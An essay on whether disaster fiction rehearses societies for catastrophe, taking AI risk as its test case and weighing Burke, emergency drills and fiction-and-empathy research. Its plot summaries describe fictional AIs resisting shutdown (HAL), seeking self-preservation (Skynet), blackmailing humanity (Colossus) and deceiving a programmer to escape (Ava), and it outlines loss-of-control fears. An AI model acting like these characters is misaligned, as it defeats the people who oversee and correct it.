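# Fiction as Rehearsal for Technological Catastrophe, and What It Could Mean for AI Risk

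## The claim that stories prepare a society for disaster

Disaster fiction consists of novels, plays, films and games about the ruin of a society by causes such as nuclear war, plague, flood and, for about the past century, machines that turn on their makers. Critics, journalists and science-fiction writers often say that a society copes better with a real catastrophe if it has already imagined one and felt some of the fear through fiction. They usually call this rehearsal. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusually good case for testing the idea, because writers had been imagining AI catastrophes for decades before any real AI gave cause for worry.

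People make this claim in stronger and weaker forms, and tend to slide from one to the next. The weakest form is that stories give an audience words and images to use when something happens, and there isn't much doubt about that. In September 2026, after a run of warnings from AI company insiders, the American radio network NPR broadcast a segment on killer-AI films. In *Cineplexity*, Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow immediately brought up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and Detrow responded to the growing role of AI in drone warfare in Ukraine by saying "friends, we saw the movie". Even people who worry about AI don't always welcome these images. In *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, Hilden describes the Terminator as a persistent foe of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and found the robot turning up in press coverage of its work.

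A stronger version is that stories get people thinking and arguing early. In *Life, but not as we know it*, the media scholar Luke Goode (2018) argues that knowledge alone will not draw citizens into debate about something both highly technical and still in the future, and that it takes "evocative stories" to catch their attention. He adopts this as an axiom from the futures researcher Riel Miller, not as a finding. TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* goes a little further and likens science fiction to a rehearsal, a safe place to try out "what if" scenarios, though it also asks whether the stories have left people too trusting or too fearful.

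In its strong form, the claim is that stories help a society do better when disaster comes, so that fewer people get hurt and somebody has a procedure ready. Nautilus' *How Science Fiction Can Save Us* explains why such preparation is needed. Nobody can say much about a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is very hard to change. Fifteen years ago, for example, few people connected social media with teenage loneliness. Somebody has to work out the consequences early, and according to Nautilus that job has traditionally fallen to science-fiction writers. An essay in the online magazine Reactor argues that Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, a 1969 novel about a people without fixed sexes, helped readers prepare for looser gender roles and so helped them build a world that had them. But that change took decades, which gave readers time to try out the new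 attitude, and disasters come with less notice.

### Burke's "equipment for living"

The idea that frightening stories do people good goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that tragedy works through pity and fear to bring about catharsis, a release or purging of those emotions. But catharsis fits poorly with the claim that stories prepare a society for disaster, since an audience that has released its fear may feel less need to act. Goode also mentions this possibility, noting that fiction can help people contain the unsettling power of AI within entertainment.

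The main early statement of the claim in its modern form is "Literature as Equipment for Living", a four-page essay by the American critic Kenneth Burke (1897–1993). The bibliography in KB Journal places it in the April 1938 issue of the magazine *Direction*. Burke began by observing, in passages that Shaplin (2017) reproduces in *Kenneth Burke*, that a dictionary of proverbs contains no "pure" literature, only "medicine" that people use to console, warn, take revenge and foretell. People coin a proverb because a situation keeps coming up and they need a name for it, so the proverb is a strategy for dealing with that situation. Burke then asked whether critics might treat the most complex works of art as "proverbs writ large", so that a tragedy or a satire would also size up a kind of situation and offer a way of dealing with it.

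Burke thought a reader takes from a novel a disposition to treat a certain kind of situation in a certain way, rather than a plan. Petermann's *Attitudes as Equipment for Living* points out that Burke used "strategy" and "attitude" more or less interchangeably, and that he thought of the process as neither fully conscious nor especially methodical. In the later *A Grammar of Motives* (1945), Burke described an attitude as an incipient act and noted that this description is ambiguous, because an attitude can be either the first step towards doing something or a substitute for doing it. Much of the disagreement over disaster fiction is about which of these a frightened audience has acquired.

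Burke also knew that the equipment stories provide could be faulty. He wrote that the wise strategist does not sit on the side of an active volcano and see it as a dormant plain, but added that often, alas, he will. Greene and Greene's *Early Disaster Cinema as Dysfunctional “Equipment for Living”* argues that disaster films equipped their viewers badly. It finds the same pattern, "a faith in systems", in three American hits, *Airport* (1970), *The Poseidon Adventure* (1972) and *The Towering Inferno* (1974). The heroes are an airport manager, a clergyman and a fire chief, each standing for an established institution, who put things right when they go wrong. On this reading, audiences of the Watergate years learned to wait for the authorities at a time when they had reason to push them. Greene and Greene infer these effects from the plots, which are weak evidence of what viewers learned,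 and the pattern fits some of the films better than others. The survivors of *The Poseidon Adventure* are people who ignore the ship's purser when he tells them to stay put. Still, if stories can prepare people for disaster, they can also prepare them badly.

Burke's theory fits recurring disasters, such as floods and epidemics, better than unprecedented ones. His proverbs name situations that recur, so generations of users have had the chance to drop proverbs that give bad advice. Nobody has been able to test stories about AI takeover this way, because no takeover has happened.

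### What people fear from AI, and the stories they already have

The fears fall roughly into four kinds. Misuse means someone deliberately uses an AI system to write malicious software, run a fraud or work out how to make a pathogen. An accident is unintended harm, as when a system that sorts hospital patients misjudges one class of cases and the staff follow its advice. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The slowest is the erosion of human influence, in which firms and governments hand over decisions one at a time, each handover sensible by itself, until nobody could practically take them back.

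Loss of control is easier to picture with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window where a programmer types instructions to a computer). A simple chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent told to find a cheaper supplier might search the web, fill in forms, write and run a small program, look at the result and try something else, with nobody approving each step. Brumfiel, NPR's science correspondent, called the present moment "sci-fi coming to life". He was thinking of how unpredictably agents can go about a task, as in the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

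The science fiction he had in mind consists of a few plots that most people in rich countries know at least vaguely. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up against the humans who exploit them. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, begins as a polite assistant and becomes a murderer. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles, and the computer joins with its Soviet counterpart to blackmail humanity. In *The Terminator* (1984), an AI called Skynet uses killer robots to try to exterminate humanity and preserve itself. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines defeated humanity long ago and now keep people in a simulated world while using their bodies as batteries. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot named Ava wins the trust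 of a young programmer, uses him to escape from her maker and leaves him locked inside the building.

Goode discusses all of these except *Colossus* and finds in each a tipping point when machine intelligence takes on a momentum of its own. That makes them stories about loss of control. Gradual erosion barely figures in them, though in *R.U.R.* Čapek's humans give up working and then stop having children well before the robots revolt. Popular fiction also has friendly machines, such as Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, but journalists don't mention him when writing about AI risk.

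### The argument in five premises

Put carefully, the claim that such stories prepare a society for disaster rests on five premises.

1. The story resembles a disaster that could happen.
2. Audiences live through that disaster in imagination.
3. Something lasting remains with them afterwards.
4. What remains transfers to the real event, meaning that people carry over what they learned from the story.
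5. The effects on individuals add up to a response by the society.

The strong version of the claim needs all five of these premises, and any one can fail while the others hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). The weak version, that people have an image ready, requires only that they remember the image.

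Greene and Greene, despite their complaints, accept that a film can give good guidance without literally resembling its viewers' lives. It does have to match reality in the parts that affect what people would do: where the danger comes from, what the early signs look like, and who is in a position to stop it. Brumfiel has long been bothered by the human batteries in *The Matrix*, which he says make no thermodynamic sense, but they seem unlikely to lead anyone to a worse decision. A mistaken idea of whether people can simply switch the machine off would be more likely to do so.

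Some scholars reject the resemblance in the case of AI. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan traces the industry's recent talk of superintelligent machines as a threat to human existence back to fiction. She calls the fear irrational and argues that it displaces responsibility for the environmental and social damage the industry is doing. If she is right, the stories distract people without preparing them for anything. But an idea that comes from fiction can still be true. Several pioneers of rocketry got the idea from novels, and rockets turned out to work. To refute the fear, a critic needs to show from evidence about AI systems themselves that they could not escape human control.

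The psychologist Keith Oatley's comparison of fiction to a flight simulator depends on the premise about imagination. Audiences have to feel the situation from the inside and, ideally, face its choices alongside the characters. They also have to experience the disaster as a disaster rather than a thrill. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* borrows François Truffaut's remark that every film about war ends up being pro-war. It argues that stories about AI do warn of destruction, but they promise a thrilling future much more loudly. If viewers mainly enjoy watching the world end, the experience may not be much use as preparation.

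It is easy to believe that stories leave a lasting impression, at least when the scenes are vivid. Detrow told his colleagues that the nuclear blast over a playground in *Terminator 2* (1991) had always frightened him and that he kept going back to it. The lesson he drew from the films was that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill people. That lesson can serve as a reason to worry, but it contains nothing a person could check or do. For the strong version of the claim to hold, people have to retain something more usable, such as a warning sign or a question to put to whoever is in charge.

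Transfer then requires people to recognize, in time to act, that a real event is of the kind they know from the story. HAL has a red light and an eerie voice, but the first sign that a real system is out of its operators' control might be an odd line in a log file. Someone who learned from films what the danger looks like could miss that sign, or could see danger in a harmless chatbot that talks strangely. The premise therefore needs evidence both that people apply what they learned from fiction and that they apply it to the right things.

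The last step, from individuals to a society, gets the least attention and may well be the weakest. Many people, or a few in the right positions, would have to draw compatible lessons and be able to act on them together. Even an effective book does not teach all its readers the same lesson. The Reactor essay concedes that preparation was uneven among Le Guin's own admirers, some of whom cannot name another female author. Goode notes that journalists use Skynet both as shorthand for the danger of advanced AI and to mock people who take that danger seriously, so people who know the same story can still disagree about the danger. Even agreement might not be enough. Brumfiel, who also covers nuclear weapons, recalled that the people who built the first ones knew it was a bad idea but went ahead because they feared that someone else would. This simplifies the history of the Manhattan Project,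 but it shows a real gap in the argument, because everyone involved can understand a danger and still be unable to stop.

### Familiarity, resilience and preparedness

Much of the disagreement about disaster fiction arises because people use "prepared" to describe different results. Familiarity is recognising an event because one has seen or read about something like it, whether or not one knows what to do. Resilience is staying psychologically steady during a real crisis. Preparedness is having the plans, skills, resources and institutions to act well when the event occurs.

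A man who has watched hospital dramas for twenty years sees a colleague collapse and stop breathing. He recognizes the emergency at once and may even shout for a defibrillator, as people on television do. But he has no idea where the office keeps one, and he has never pressed on anyone's chest and doesn't know how hard to press. He is familiar with the emergency but not prepared for it. Calmness is separate from both. He could be quite calm and no help at all, while a coworker who once took a first-aid course could give chest compressions properly with shaking hands.

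The colleague needs more than someone who knows what to do. Somebody must have bought the defibrillator, hung it on a wall and checked its battery, and an ambulance service must be available to take over. Television can't supply any of that directly, but it could help indirectly if it led enough viewers to press their employers to buy defibrillators. Fiction would most plausibly prepare a country for AI in the same indirect way. If every adult in a country has seen *The Terminator* but no official knows who may order a data centre to shut down, the country is only as prepared as the man at the desk.

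## What makes an activity a rehearsal

The verb "rehearse" has two senses that are easily confused in discussions of disaster fiction. In the older sense, to rehearse something is to recount it, as a speaker rehearses a list of grievances. Every novel about a nuclear war rehearses one in this sense, and can do so without preparing its readers. The claim that fiction prepares people needs the theatrical sense, in which to rehearse is to practise one's part in an expected event, with correction, so as to perform better when it comes.

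### From the stage to the fire drill

An actor rehearsing the part of Laertes in *Hamlet* knows which play the company is staging and which part is his. He learns the final duel by fighting it, because reading the stage directions wouldn't teach him where to put his feet. When he lunges at the wrong moment, someone stops him and shows him what to do, and he tries again, perhaps fifty times. He is preparing for a first night whose date is already set.

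A rehearsal therefore has six conditions: a specified event, a part of one's own, actions one actually performs, correction, repetition, and an occasion on which one will play the part. Emergency drills can meet all six, though the occasion is less definite, because nobody knows when a fire will happen and most offices that hold fire drills never burn down. The last condition is still met if staff have good reason to think they may need to leave quickly one day, and an alarm will signal when to go.

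People tend to forget that a rehearsal exposes mistakes so that they can be corrected. *The myth of preparedness*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, quotes a report on an aircraft evacuation exercise in which two of the cabin crew played dead. Passengers at the front of the cabin didn't realise this, and many stayed in their seats, waiting for the crew to lead them. The organisers learned something they could act on. Someone watching the same accident in a film may be just as inclined to stay seated, but neither he nor anyone else would find that out from his watching it.

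British government guidance quoted in CREST's *Terrorism-Related Simulations* warns that people may place "false confidence" in a written plan until they have tested it in an exercise. Plans also need to be exercised repeatedly. England's health service requires its hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years. In a tabletop exercise, participants play assigned roles in a structured discussion of an unfolding hypothetical crisis.

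### Rehearsing for nuclear war

During the Cold War, governments tried to rehearse whole populations for a kind of war that nobody had ever fought. Davis (2007), a historian of performance, treats these civil defence exercises as a form of theatre in *Stages of Emergency*, which compares those held in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom in the 1950s and 1960s. Schoolchildren practised "duck and cover", housewives arranged protection for their homes, and clergy trained to manage shelters. Volunteers stayed shut away for up to two weeks so that planners could see how they lived and got on. In British first-aid training, people acted out injuries and psychological shock for others to treat. Civil servants ran their own exercises in secret.

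Two people can take part in the same disaster exercise and only one of them be rehearsing, because being present at an imagined disaster, or even being moved by it, is not enough. A clergyman learning to run a shelter was clearly rehearsing. The Boy Scouts whom organisers recruited as mock casualties are a less clear case, since they were there so that others could practise, and nobody would later need them to lie on the ground and groan.

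The public exercises also left out a detailed picture of a devastated country. *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* argues that American planners set out to portray an "ideal" nuclear war, one that people could survive through their own efforts, because they wanted to convince the public that self-protection would work. The unpublicised exercises did try to anticipate the global effects of a nuclear war, which suggests that officials were practising for a bigger disaster than the one they showed to citizens.

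Civil defence exercises also left out prevention. In 1963 the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) produced a mock civil defence exercise on paper, which Douthwaite (2025), in *A Battleground of Facts*, describes as a way of making the public aware of the government's plans. The campaigners complained that civil defence weakened people's determination to stop a nuclear war. *The myth of preparedness* makes much the same criticism of recent British counterterrorism exercises, which begin with the explosion and treat its causes as irrelevant. The criticism is a little unfair to drills, since people don't expect a fire drill to prevent fires, but it matters a good deal for any disaster that is easier to prevent than to survive.

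Nuclear war never happened, so nobody found out whether the clergy could have run the shelters. The historian Kenneth Osgood, reviewing Davis, wrote of the "futility" of planning for such a war. If he is right, an activity can meet every condition for being a rehearsal and still be worthless, because the planners prepared for the wrong event or for one that practice could not help with.

### Six activities compared

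The table applies the conditions to six activities in their ordinary form.

| Activity | Specified event | Part of one's own | Actions performed | Correction | Repetition | Expected occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire drill | Yes | Yes | Yes | If someone checks | Yes | Yes |
| Flight simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tabletop exercise | Yes | Yes | In words only | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
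| Athlete's mental practice | Yes | Yes | In imagination only | Athlete's own | Yes | Yes |
| Novel | Yes | No | No | No | If reread | Seldom |
| Film | Yes | No | No | No | If rewatched | Seldom |

A flight simulator is the best rehearsal of the three, because a pilot can lose an engine on take-off ten times in an afternoon, with controls that respond to whatever she does and an instructor watching. A tabletop exercise provides less feedback. A manager who says "I'd ring the duty officer" won't discover that the number on the list is out of date. An athlete going over a dive in her head gets even less, since nobody else can see her mistakes, but she has probably done the dive many times with a coach and knows what a bad one feels like.

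Novels and films give the audience no role to play, nothing to do and nobody to correct its mistakes. People can return to them, as Detrow did to *Terminator 2*, but he saw the same blast every time and could never have done anything differently. Novels have a slight advantage because a reader can stop before a decision and consider what she would do, while a film in a cinema keeps going, though neither form requires this.

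Reading fiction can sometimes come close to rehearsal. Suppose the duty officer at an AI company reads a story about someone in the same job, stops when the character has to decide whether to shut a system down, writes out her own answer and discusses it with a colleague. She then has a part, something like an action, and some correction. Some organisations write fiction and run exercises about AI failures for people in her position, which is much closer to a tabletop exercise than to watching *The Matrix*.

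### What practice does for people

Mental practice is the best-studied activity that, like reading, takes place entirely in the head. In *Does Mental Practice Enhance Performance*, Driskell, Copper and Moran (1994) conducted a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments. They defined mental practice as the cognitive rehearsal of a task before performing it, and criticized other researchers for defining it "so loosely as to include almost any type of mental preparation". Using their stricter definition, they found that mental practice had a positive and statistically significant effect on performance. Writing about fiction has come to use "rehearsal" in roughly the loose way they criticized.

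Two other meta-analyses estimate its size. *The Effects of Mental Practice on Motor Skill Learning and Performance*, an earlier analysis of 60 studies, found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations. *The effects of imagery interventions in sports* found 0.43, though that figure includes outcomes such as motivation as well as performance. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 would lift an average performer from the 50th percentile of the unpractised group to about the 67th. Researchers still disagree about the size, which is one reason *Does mental practice still enhance performance* repeats the 1994 analysis on newer studies.

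Driskell and colleagues also found that the benefit of mental practice varied with the type of task, how long people practised and how much time passed before they had to perform. These findings are hard to apply to fiction because people in the studies practised a task they had chosen or been given, usually one they would soon perform, and filmgoers do neither. *Physical practice, mental practice or both* (Jiménez Díaz, Chaves Castro and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2014 result in which mental practice did not help people learn a task they had no previous experience of. This is only one result, but it may be relevant because nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

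The evidence for full emergency exercises is in some ways weaker. In 2017, Skryabina et al. reviewed 86 studies of exercises for health workers. Participants knew more about plans and procedures afterwards and felt more competent and confident, and organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few of the studies had looked at whether these benefits lasted or led to a better response in a real emergency, and the answer was unclear. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025), Chambers, Khan and colleagues still called the effect on real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research. Their own review was about how to design exercises well. Most of its 15 studies relied on participants' questionnaires, debriefs and organisers' reflections, and only six reported enough detail to satisfy more than half of a standard quality checklist.

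Researchers usually evaluate an exercise by asking the participants about it. *Collaboration Exercises in Emergency Work*, by Carlström, Berlin and colleagues, combined seven articles on exercises in Norway and Sweden that all used the same questionnaire. The 477 participants gave the exercises an average of 3.54 out of 5 for learning and 3.64 for usefulness. These scores are opinions, and people can enjoy an exercise and feel readier without getting better at the job. Skryabina, Riley and Amlôt attribute this problem partly to a lack of reliable and validated tools for evaluating exercises. A deeper reason is that mass-casualty emergencies are rare and come without warning, so researchers can seldom compare people who had practised for one with people who hadn't.

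Manchester provided such a comparison in 2017. On 22 March, in Exercise Elsa, 108 health workers, mostly commanders, talked through an imagined disaster with about 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff worked in real time through a simulated bombing and gun attack at the city's airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to that year's attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester.

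The 36 respondents who had been through an exercise rated their training higher than the rest did, with an average of 3.61 against 3.06. The two groups rated their own response to the event almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94, and chance could easily explain that difference. The paper nonetheless claims "strong objective evidence" that exercises and training improved the response, which a survey and interviews with volunteers seem unable to provide.

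Still, the comparison probably understates the benefit, because anything that helped both groups would not appear as a difference between them. Staff who had missed the exercises worked that night beside colleagues who had attended, and the whole region followed a new plan for distributing casualties. One interviewee said managers would not have used the plan without the confidence that Socrates gave them. Interviewees also described specific changes. One left space in the operating theatre for head injuries, having learned to do so in the exercise, and others had dealt with a problem in the supply of blood before the attack. These accounts are better evidence than the ratings because they describe things people did differently.

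Acting out a disaster may also have helped more than talking about one. Of the participants in Socrates, which was acted out, 24 of 28 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of 13 for Elsa, which was a discussion. The samples are small, a few people attended both, and the commanders at Elsa had different jobs. But if discussing a disaster in one's own professional role helps less than working through it, watching strangers deal with one on a screen probably helps even less.

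### If fiction rehearses something other than actions

People who value disaster fiction could object that this argument is about physical skills, such as disarming a missile, which no sensible person expects *Colossus* to teach. They could say that fiction lets people practise emotions, concepts or public debate, and that these could matter more. This is a fair reply, but it makes three separate claims in place of the original one, and the evidence from drills does not apply to any of them.

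Designers of exercises want what Chambers and colleagues call psychological fidelity, meaning that the scenario prompts the thoughts, behaviour and feelings that a real event would. A good film may well frighten its viewers more than a meeting-room exercise frightens officials, but feeling fear is different from practising how to respond to it. One of the Manchester interviewees panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found the card listing the tasks for that role and "fell into training mode". To show that films prepare people in a similar way, researchers would need to follow people into a real crisis, record what they did as well as how they felt, and compare heavy viewers of such films with otherwise similar people who avoid them. They would also need to allow for the likelihood that calmer people choose scarier films.

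Evidence that fiction teaches concepts would have to separate better judgement from greater suspicion. Suppose readers look at 20 reports of odd behaviour by AI systems, of which 10 are serious and 10 harmless. Before reading a novel, they flag 5 of the serious reports and 2 of the harmless ones. If they flag 8 serious and 5 harmless reports afterwards, the novel has made them more suspicious but no better at telling the two kinds apart. If they flag 8 serious and 2 harmless reports, their judgement has improved. Asking readers only whether they feel better informed or more worried would miss this difference.

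The word "rehearsal" best fits public debate, because citizens take part themselves, arguing is the very action they are practicing, opponents correct them, and the argument recurs. CND's mock exercise worked this way, using an imagined attack to get people arguing about a real policy. But the story only starts the argument, and the practice comes from arguing. It is also doubtful that people arguing today about who should be allowed to shut down an AI system are rehearsing at all, because that decision is already a real one. To test Goode's assumption that stories draw citizens into such debates, a historian would look for cases in which a story led people to raise a problem earlier than they otherwise would have, trace how raising it led to a law or procedure, and compare these cases with similar technologies that nobody had written stories about.

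## Fiction as mental simulation

If fiction gives people practice at something other than physical action, it is most likely practice at dealing with other people. Keith Oatley, a cognitive psychologist and novelist at the University of Toronto, and Raymond Mar, a psychologist at York University, have built a theory on this idea, and they and others have tested parts of it. Oatley and Mar describe what readers do as mental simulation, which means running through a situation in the mind, including its emotions and choices, without being in it.

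### How a story runs in a reader's mind

In *The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience*, Mar and Oatley use "simulation" in two senses. A story is a simulation because, like a weather forecaster's computer model, it represents a complicated system by a few of its parts and shows how they affect each other. Reading is also a simulation, because the model runs in the reader's mind and produces feelings as it runs.

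Novelists first have to leave things out, because even a walk to buy a newspaper contains enough detail to fill volumes. They keep what bears on the characters' goals, simplify it, and compress a thirty-year marriage into a few evenings' reading. Mar and Oatley think this makes a story more useful. They compare it to the equation for a pendulum, which ignores the colour of the weight and so also applies to car suspensions and electrical circuits. A novel about one jealous husband may likewise apply to others.

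The reader then takes on a character's goal. Oatley (1999), in *Meetings of minds*, says that this uses the "planning processor", the part of the mind that works out, for example, that you need to buy a card and a stamp before you can send a friend a birthday card. Readers use it to consider how a character's plan might turn out and to infer what she wants from what she has done. They feel emotions when the plan succeeds or fails.

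*The mind's flight simulator* (Oatley, 2008) uses the example of a dance near the beginning of *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen tells the reader almost nothing about the room or the music. Elizabeth Bennet wants to marry, so the reader adopts that goal and the obvious plan of dancing with eligible men. But Mr Darcy, the most eligible man there, refuses to dance with her, and she overhears him say that she isn't handsome enough to tempt him. The plan has failed, and the reader feels stung. Oatley stresses that readers feel "Not Elizabeth's emotions, but our own", and the scene supports this, since Elizabeth tells her friends about it as a funny story. The reader then uses the planning process in reverse, working back from Darcy's actions to his character, and decides that he is proud and disagreeable. Several hundred pages later this judgment turns out to be at best half right, and the reader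 may be slower to judge the next person who is rude at a party.

Oatley compares that last step to a flight simulator. He reasons that just as time in a simulator helps people learn to fly, time in simulated social situations should make people better at real ones. Mar and Oatley say that following a character through a painful break-up gives readers knowledge they can use in their own break-ups, and that fiction lets people find out what war might be like without being injured or traumatised. They admit that the evidence for some parts of their argument is "spotty".

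### What the tests found

Mar, Oatley and colleagues (2006), in *Bookworms versus nerds*, recruited 94 people from around the University of Toronto. Because people tend to exaggerate how much they read, the researchers estimated participants' reading by showing them 140 names and asking which belonged to authors. Fifty were fiction writers, fifty were non-fiction writers and forty were not authors. The participants then took two main tests of social ability. In the Eyes test, they looked at 36 photographs showing only a person's eyes and chose which of four words best described what the person was feeling or thinking. In the other, they watched 15 short videos of real interactions and answered questions such as which of two children, if either, belonged to the two adults in the scene.

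People who recognised more fiction writers generally did better, even after the researchers allowed for age, intelligence, experience with English and exposure to non-fiction. Those who recognised more non-fiction writers generally did worse. Mar and colleagues gave three possible explanations: novels teach facts about people, novels exercise the skill of understanding them, or people who already have the skill enjoy novels more. If only the last is true, the result doesn't support the idea that fiction trains social skills as a flight simulator trains pilots. In *Exploring the link between reading fiction and empathy*, Mar, Oatley and Peterson later found that the link remained after they allowed for gender, openness to experience and a tendency to get absorbed in stories. Personality is therefore less likely to explain the result, but people who are good at understanding others could still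 be choosing novels.

The link is also modest. In 2017 Mumper and Gerrig combined 14 such studies and found an average correlation of .21 between exposure to fiction and the ability to infer what others are thinking. Someone who has read more fiction than 84 per cent of people would therefore be expected to score at about the 58th percentile on that ability. The correlations between exposure to fiction and people's own ratings of their empathy were under .08.

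An experiment can show which way the influence runs, because the researchers decide who reads what. In 2013 Kidd and Castano assigned people to read literary fiction, popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing, and the readers of literary fiction scored highest on the Eyes test. Black, Barnes and colleagues, in *Stories and Their Role in Social Cognition*, report that large attempts to replicate this found no consistent effect, though they note one exception. One of the failed replications, by Panero and colleagues, did find a correlation of .47 between lifetime fiction reading and test scores among about 790 people. Reading fiction for years may improve scores even if reading one story doesn't. Or people with large vocabularies may both read more and do better on the test, which asks them to choose between words like "flustered" and "convinced".

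Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) combined 14 experiments, most of which had people read one short text, and found that reading fiction improved social understanding by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. According to Black and colleagues, this meta-analysis found no effect when the Eyes test was analysed separately. In *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (2024), Wimmer, Currie and colleagues carried out two much larger meta-analyses. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to suit the results. Across 70 experiments, reading fiction produced an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21). Of the outcomes measured, only empathy and the understanding of other minds improved significantly. Across 114 correlational studies, lifetime reading of fiction had an average correlation of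 .16 with cognitive abilities, and the correlation was strongest for verbal abilities.

An effect of 0.14 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. If researchers randomly paired people who had just read fiction with people who hadn't, the fiction reader would score higher in about 54 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. The effect is about a third as large as the one the meta-analyses of mental practice found for athletes and others practising a specific task.

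The effect may also be short-lived. Wimmer and colleagues point out that a single short story can't amount to systematic training, so the experiments may have measured priming, in which doing one thing briefly makes a related thing easier. Thinking about Elizabeth and Darcy, for example, may make readers more inclined to think about people for a while. This weakens the experiments as evidence for Oatley, but it also means that their small effects don't refute him, because one short story is too little practice to test whether fiction trains readers the way a flight simulator trains pilots.

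Oatley's review *Fiction* (2016) states without qualification that people who read fiction improve their understanding of others. Black and colleagues, who include Oatley and Mar, are more careful in their chapter. They call the correlational evidence robust and the experimental results mixed, and ask for studies that follow readers over time. Their account is the better guide to the evidence, which shows a small link between fiction and social understanding. Nobody yet knows how much of that link comes from reading.

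One of the group's own experiments also raises a problem for using stories to prepare a whole society. Djikic, Oatley and others gave some people Chekhov's "The Lady with the Little Dog", about a holiday affair, and gave others the same events rewritten as a divorce court transcript. The readers of Chekhov changed more in how they described their own personalities, but in different directions, depending on what they had felt as they read. Oatley considers this good in literature, and it probably is, but a public that reacted to a story about AI in this way would not learn a shared lesson.

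### Practising on threats

Break-ups and dances are very different from disasters. The idea that simulation prepares people for danger comes partly from research on dreams. In 2000 the Finnish psychologist Antti Revonsuo proposed that dreaming evolved to simulate threats. Dreams contain many chases and attacks, and he argued that ancestors who practised noticing and escaping danger while asleep were more likely to survive it when awake. Mathias Clasen, a Danish scholar of horror, has similarly argued that frightening stories appeal to people because they offer experience of danger at almost no risk. These are arguments about why people might have come to dream or to like horror. Even if they are right, watching horror may not make modern viewers any better at handling modern dangers.

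*Surfing uncertainty with screams* (Miller, White and Scrivner, 2024) tries to explain how such learning could work using predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. On this account, people feel good when their prediction errors shrink faster than they expected, so they seek out situations that are neither completely predictable nor completely baffling. Horror films are designed to create such situations. The viewer knows that the killer will strike but not when, and the film sometimes builds up to a shock that never comes. Since threats to survival matter more than other uncertainties, the viewer pays close attention.

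Miller and colleagues think viewers could learn about both the world and themselves from this kind of simulation. Rentals of *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus, shot up in 2020, and the researchers suggest the film could have taught people to watch hospital admissions and supply chains in a pandemic. Viewers might also discover that their fear rises and then falls, and that slow breathing helps. The paper is a theoretical argument and reports no new experiment. It cites a survey of horror fans early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but that survey measured resilience rather than skill.

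Learning from a film like *Contagion* could give viewers false confidence. According to Miller and colleagues, viewers who consider a film reliable become more confident that their own actions would work in such a crisis, which makes them less anxious. This effect depends only on the film seeming reliable, so a film full of bad advice could also leave viewers calm and confident but wrong about what to do. An untested emergency plan carries the same risk.

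Their explanation of why monsters are frightening also counts against horror as preparation for AI. Film monsters tend to have the features of the big cats and other predators that hunted human ancestors, such as claws, sharp teeth and a habit of lying in wait. A chainsaw, they note, is a poor weapon for killing a group of teenagers, because it is heavy and noisy and may run out of fuel. Film-makers use it because it roars and has teeth. They choose threats for how frightening they are, which needn't depend on how likely or deadly they are. In *The Terminator*, the killer has a metal skull and red eyes. The film follows him as he stalks one woman through Los Angeles at night, and hardly shows the nuclear war in which Skynet kills billions of people.

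### From understanding people to handling a disaster

Better social understanding could help in a disaster. Suppose the duty officer at an AI company asks an engineer whether a system is behaving normally, and the engineer says yes a little too quickly. An officer who reads people well might realise that the engineer is afraid to admit a mistake, and ask again. Nobody has tested whether reading novels makes this more likely, and naming the expression in a photograph is a very different task. The officer would also have to know how to act on the answer.

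Black and colleagues use a framework of Mar's to distinguish two ways stories might teach. Stories might exercise mental processes, such as working out what someone else is thinking, or they might supply knowledge. For stories to supply knowledge, their content must be at least somewhat accurate, and people must remember it and apply it in real life. There is less evidence so far for this second route, but it matters more for disasters, because people need to know something true about how a loss of control might begin in order to recognise one.

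In the best-known scene of *2001*, the astronaut Dave Bowman is outside his ship in a small pod and asks HAL to open the doors. The viewer takes on his goal of getting back inside and his plan of asking HAL. HAL politely refuses, and the viewer feels dread. Running the planner backwards, the viewer works out that HAL knows the crew meant to disconnect it and has decided to stop them. The scene contains all the steps in Oatley's theory, but the backward step only works because Kubrick gave HAL motives that a person could have. Mar and Oatley observe that even novels with objects as characters give those objects human desires and personalities. This is hard to avoid if readers can only use their own planning to simulate the story. A real AI system might go wrong for reasons no human villain would have, and the viewer has had no practice in working those out.

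Film may be a further problem, because most people know AI catastrophes from the screen. In the 1999 paper, Oatley distinguished identifying with a character from merely watching one, and thought that films favour watching. He described the pleasure of the cinema as "meeting without responsibility". Black and colleagues see no good evidence that the medium makes much difference to social understanding, but Wimmer and colleagues found a larger benefit from reading fiction when experimenters compared it with watching fiction than when they compared it with reading non-fiction.

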